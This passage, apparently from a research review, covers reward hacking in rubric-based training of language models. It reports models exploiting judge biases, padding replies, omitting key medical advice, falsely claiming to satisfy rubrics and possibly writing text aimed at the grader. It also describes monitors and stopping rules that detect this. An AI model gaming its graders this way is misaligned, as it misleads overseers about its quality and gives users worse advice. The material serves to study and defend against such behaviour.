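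The paper attributes this to the usual practice of adding up points. If ten criteria carry one point each and one of them requires emergency advice, a reply can omit that advice and still score 0.9. In a longer rubric, it can make up the lost point by adding a reminder to drink water. The alternative is to group related criteria and give credit only when a reply meets all of them. If the emergency advice belongs to a group of three, a reply that omits it loses all three points and scores 0.7.

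| Change to the training score | Score on general criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Points added up as usual | 26.0 |
| Replies limited to half the length | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void the credit | 36.8 |

The wording of the criteria stayed the same in the second, fourth and fifth rows, so the method of combining them must account for part of the loss. But the best alternative recovered only 38% of it, so missing criteria could also account for much of the loss. The effect also depends on the task. In creative and other writing, quality on a comparable measure rose by 16 points under ordinary addition.

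Grouping criteria has a drawback that the paper doesn't fully test. A grouped criterion is compound, and judges often give credit for a compound criterion when a reply meets only part of it. In the study, the judge gave a single verdict on each group. An evaluator could instead ask the judge about each criterion separately and have a program award the group's points only if all the verdicts are positive.

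The same paper describes a cheap test that can be run before any training and could have predicted what the model would learn. The test measures how the score changes when the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts are edited. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

### Training with a known bias

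In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a model starts exploiting its judge. Wang and colleagues added a bias of their own so they could tell when this happened. One judge scored each reply against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the reply had a chosen feature. The bonus was large, since a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success. The team trained Qwen3-4B in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

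| Training prompts | Rewarded feature | Link with good replies early in training (odds ratio) | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Required format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

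An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and bad replies, and a lower ratio means it was more common in bad ones. Within each set of prompts, exploitation began sooner when the feature was more strongly linked with good replies. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but this order makes sense because a feature that often accompanies quality is rewarded along with it from the start. Such features are also hard to spot in an agreement check, because a judge that rewards them is usually right.

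The damage varied with the type of bias. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on HealthBench prompts raised the score to 47.4 with no added bias and to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

The team also built an AI agent that reads training logs, compares early replies with late ones and estimates when exploitation began. It had access to the total scores but not the added bonus. Its best version's estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, compared with 198 for the best general coding agent. Two simpler monitors, which checked each step separately, failed to detect exploitation in three of the six runs. Comparing replies over time therefore seems important. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

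### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make exploitation less rewarding. At each training step, their method ignores a random share of the criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always raise the score. The remaining criteria are the same for all replies to a prompt, which keeps their scores comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded replies to separate test prompts.

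Without dropout, the medical score Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same replies kept rising to 72%. The next table gives Claude's scores for this model size.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
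| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given 67.5%, ten points more than continuing with dropout. A reliable stopping rule therefore helps more than dropout, although the two can work together. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower score late in training than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

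The medical gains are also uncertain. With a 4-billion-parameter model, dropping half of the criteria raised the late medical score from 23.2% to 26.2%, but a repeat of that run scored 23.1%, which is no gain. The seven-point gain in science looks more solid, but it comes from a single run per setting.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises that to 50%. In the main comparisons, group dropping added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model.

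Developers can combine dropout with repairs to the rubric before training, which *RubricArmor* recommends.

### Warning signs and stopping rules

A rising score from the training judge is not evidence of improvement, because training would raise that score whether or not the model improved. The clearest warning is a second, independent score that levels off or falls while the training judge's score keeps rising. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gets its second score from two judges of different model families, which are given a reference answer but not the training rubric.

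A second rubric may not be enough to show whether training improved a model's replies. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains with one set of criteria and evaluates with separate physician-written rubrics, so the model isn't graded on the criteria it trained for. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on physician-written criteria for individual cases rose while the replies got worse by the general criteria. The second score needs to measure something that adding material can't improve, such as whether the main advice is right and easy to find.

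The replies themselves contain other signs:

- They get much longer, or start to follow one template. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every late reply reached the length limit.
- They assert their own quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the required explanation was missing. Its remedy is to make the judge quote the passage that earns each credit, and to remove the credit if the quotation is only a heading or doesn't exist.
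- Too many get full marks. In the same study, all eight replies to a prompt eventually received full credit for 41.2% of prompts. The rubric score could no longer tell those replies apart.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. The developer shows the model the rubric, has it write ten replies to each prompt, and measures how probable the model finds those replies with and without the rubric in view:

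gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the model already tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked. The gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs, but the weak judge's own score gave no indication that training should stop.

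This signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how much of the rubric the model has learned. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the panel working without rubrics preferred the original model. A developer who relied on the gap alone would have continued training.

Measurements are a better guide to when to stop training than a fixed time. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for stopping training jobs early. Stopping every job at a set point also cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the jobs with reward hacking and cut short 24.7% of the healthy ones. A rule based on a separate evaluation score cut short 1.5% of the healthy jobs. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how polarised the rewards become, and this gave a warning one round of training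 before performance collapsed.

The failures above can all occur without a model intending to deceive its judge, but a more capable model might deceive it deliberately, for example by writing text aimed at the grader instead of the user. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold in that case. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the final judge and its rubric out of training and having people read some of the highest-scoring replies.

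### Where expert grading belongs

Experts can't supply the training scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used 12,519 prompts, with five passes through the data and 16 replies per prompt in each pass, about a million replies in total. Grading them at five minutes each would take more than 80,000 hours. Experts are much more useful at a few points in the process.

Before training, experts can specify which omissions should make a reply fail regardless of what else it contains. They can also read the edited replies that score higher without being better. Errors in the experts' labels matter more in training than in an evaluation, because training rewards replies that exploit those errors.

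During training, experts can compare replies from the current model with replies from the original one, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which reply. Comparing 100 pairs at each of four checkpoints would take about 67 hours at ten minutes per pair. If experts preferred the original in 78 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 86%, which is more than enough to justify stopping. A split of 55 to 45 would not show which model they prefer. Each checkpoint needs new replies from the current model, because labels from before training cover few of the kinds of replies it has since learned to write.

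Developers can also use fresh expert labels to update the judge. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of training over k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

After training, a blind comparison on new prompts shows whether the chosen checkpoint is really better. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared Gemini 3.5 Flash with a version trained in simulated consultations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's management plan in 75.3% of 97 cases. An automated grader's score for overall management quality had risen by only 0.10 points, from 4.72 to 4.82, so in this case the experts found a larger improvement than the automated score suggested.
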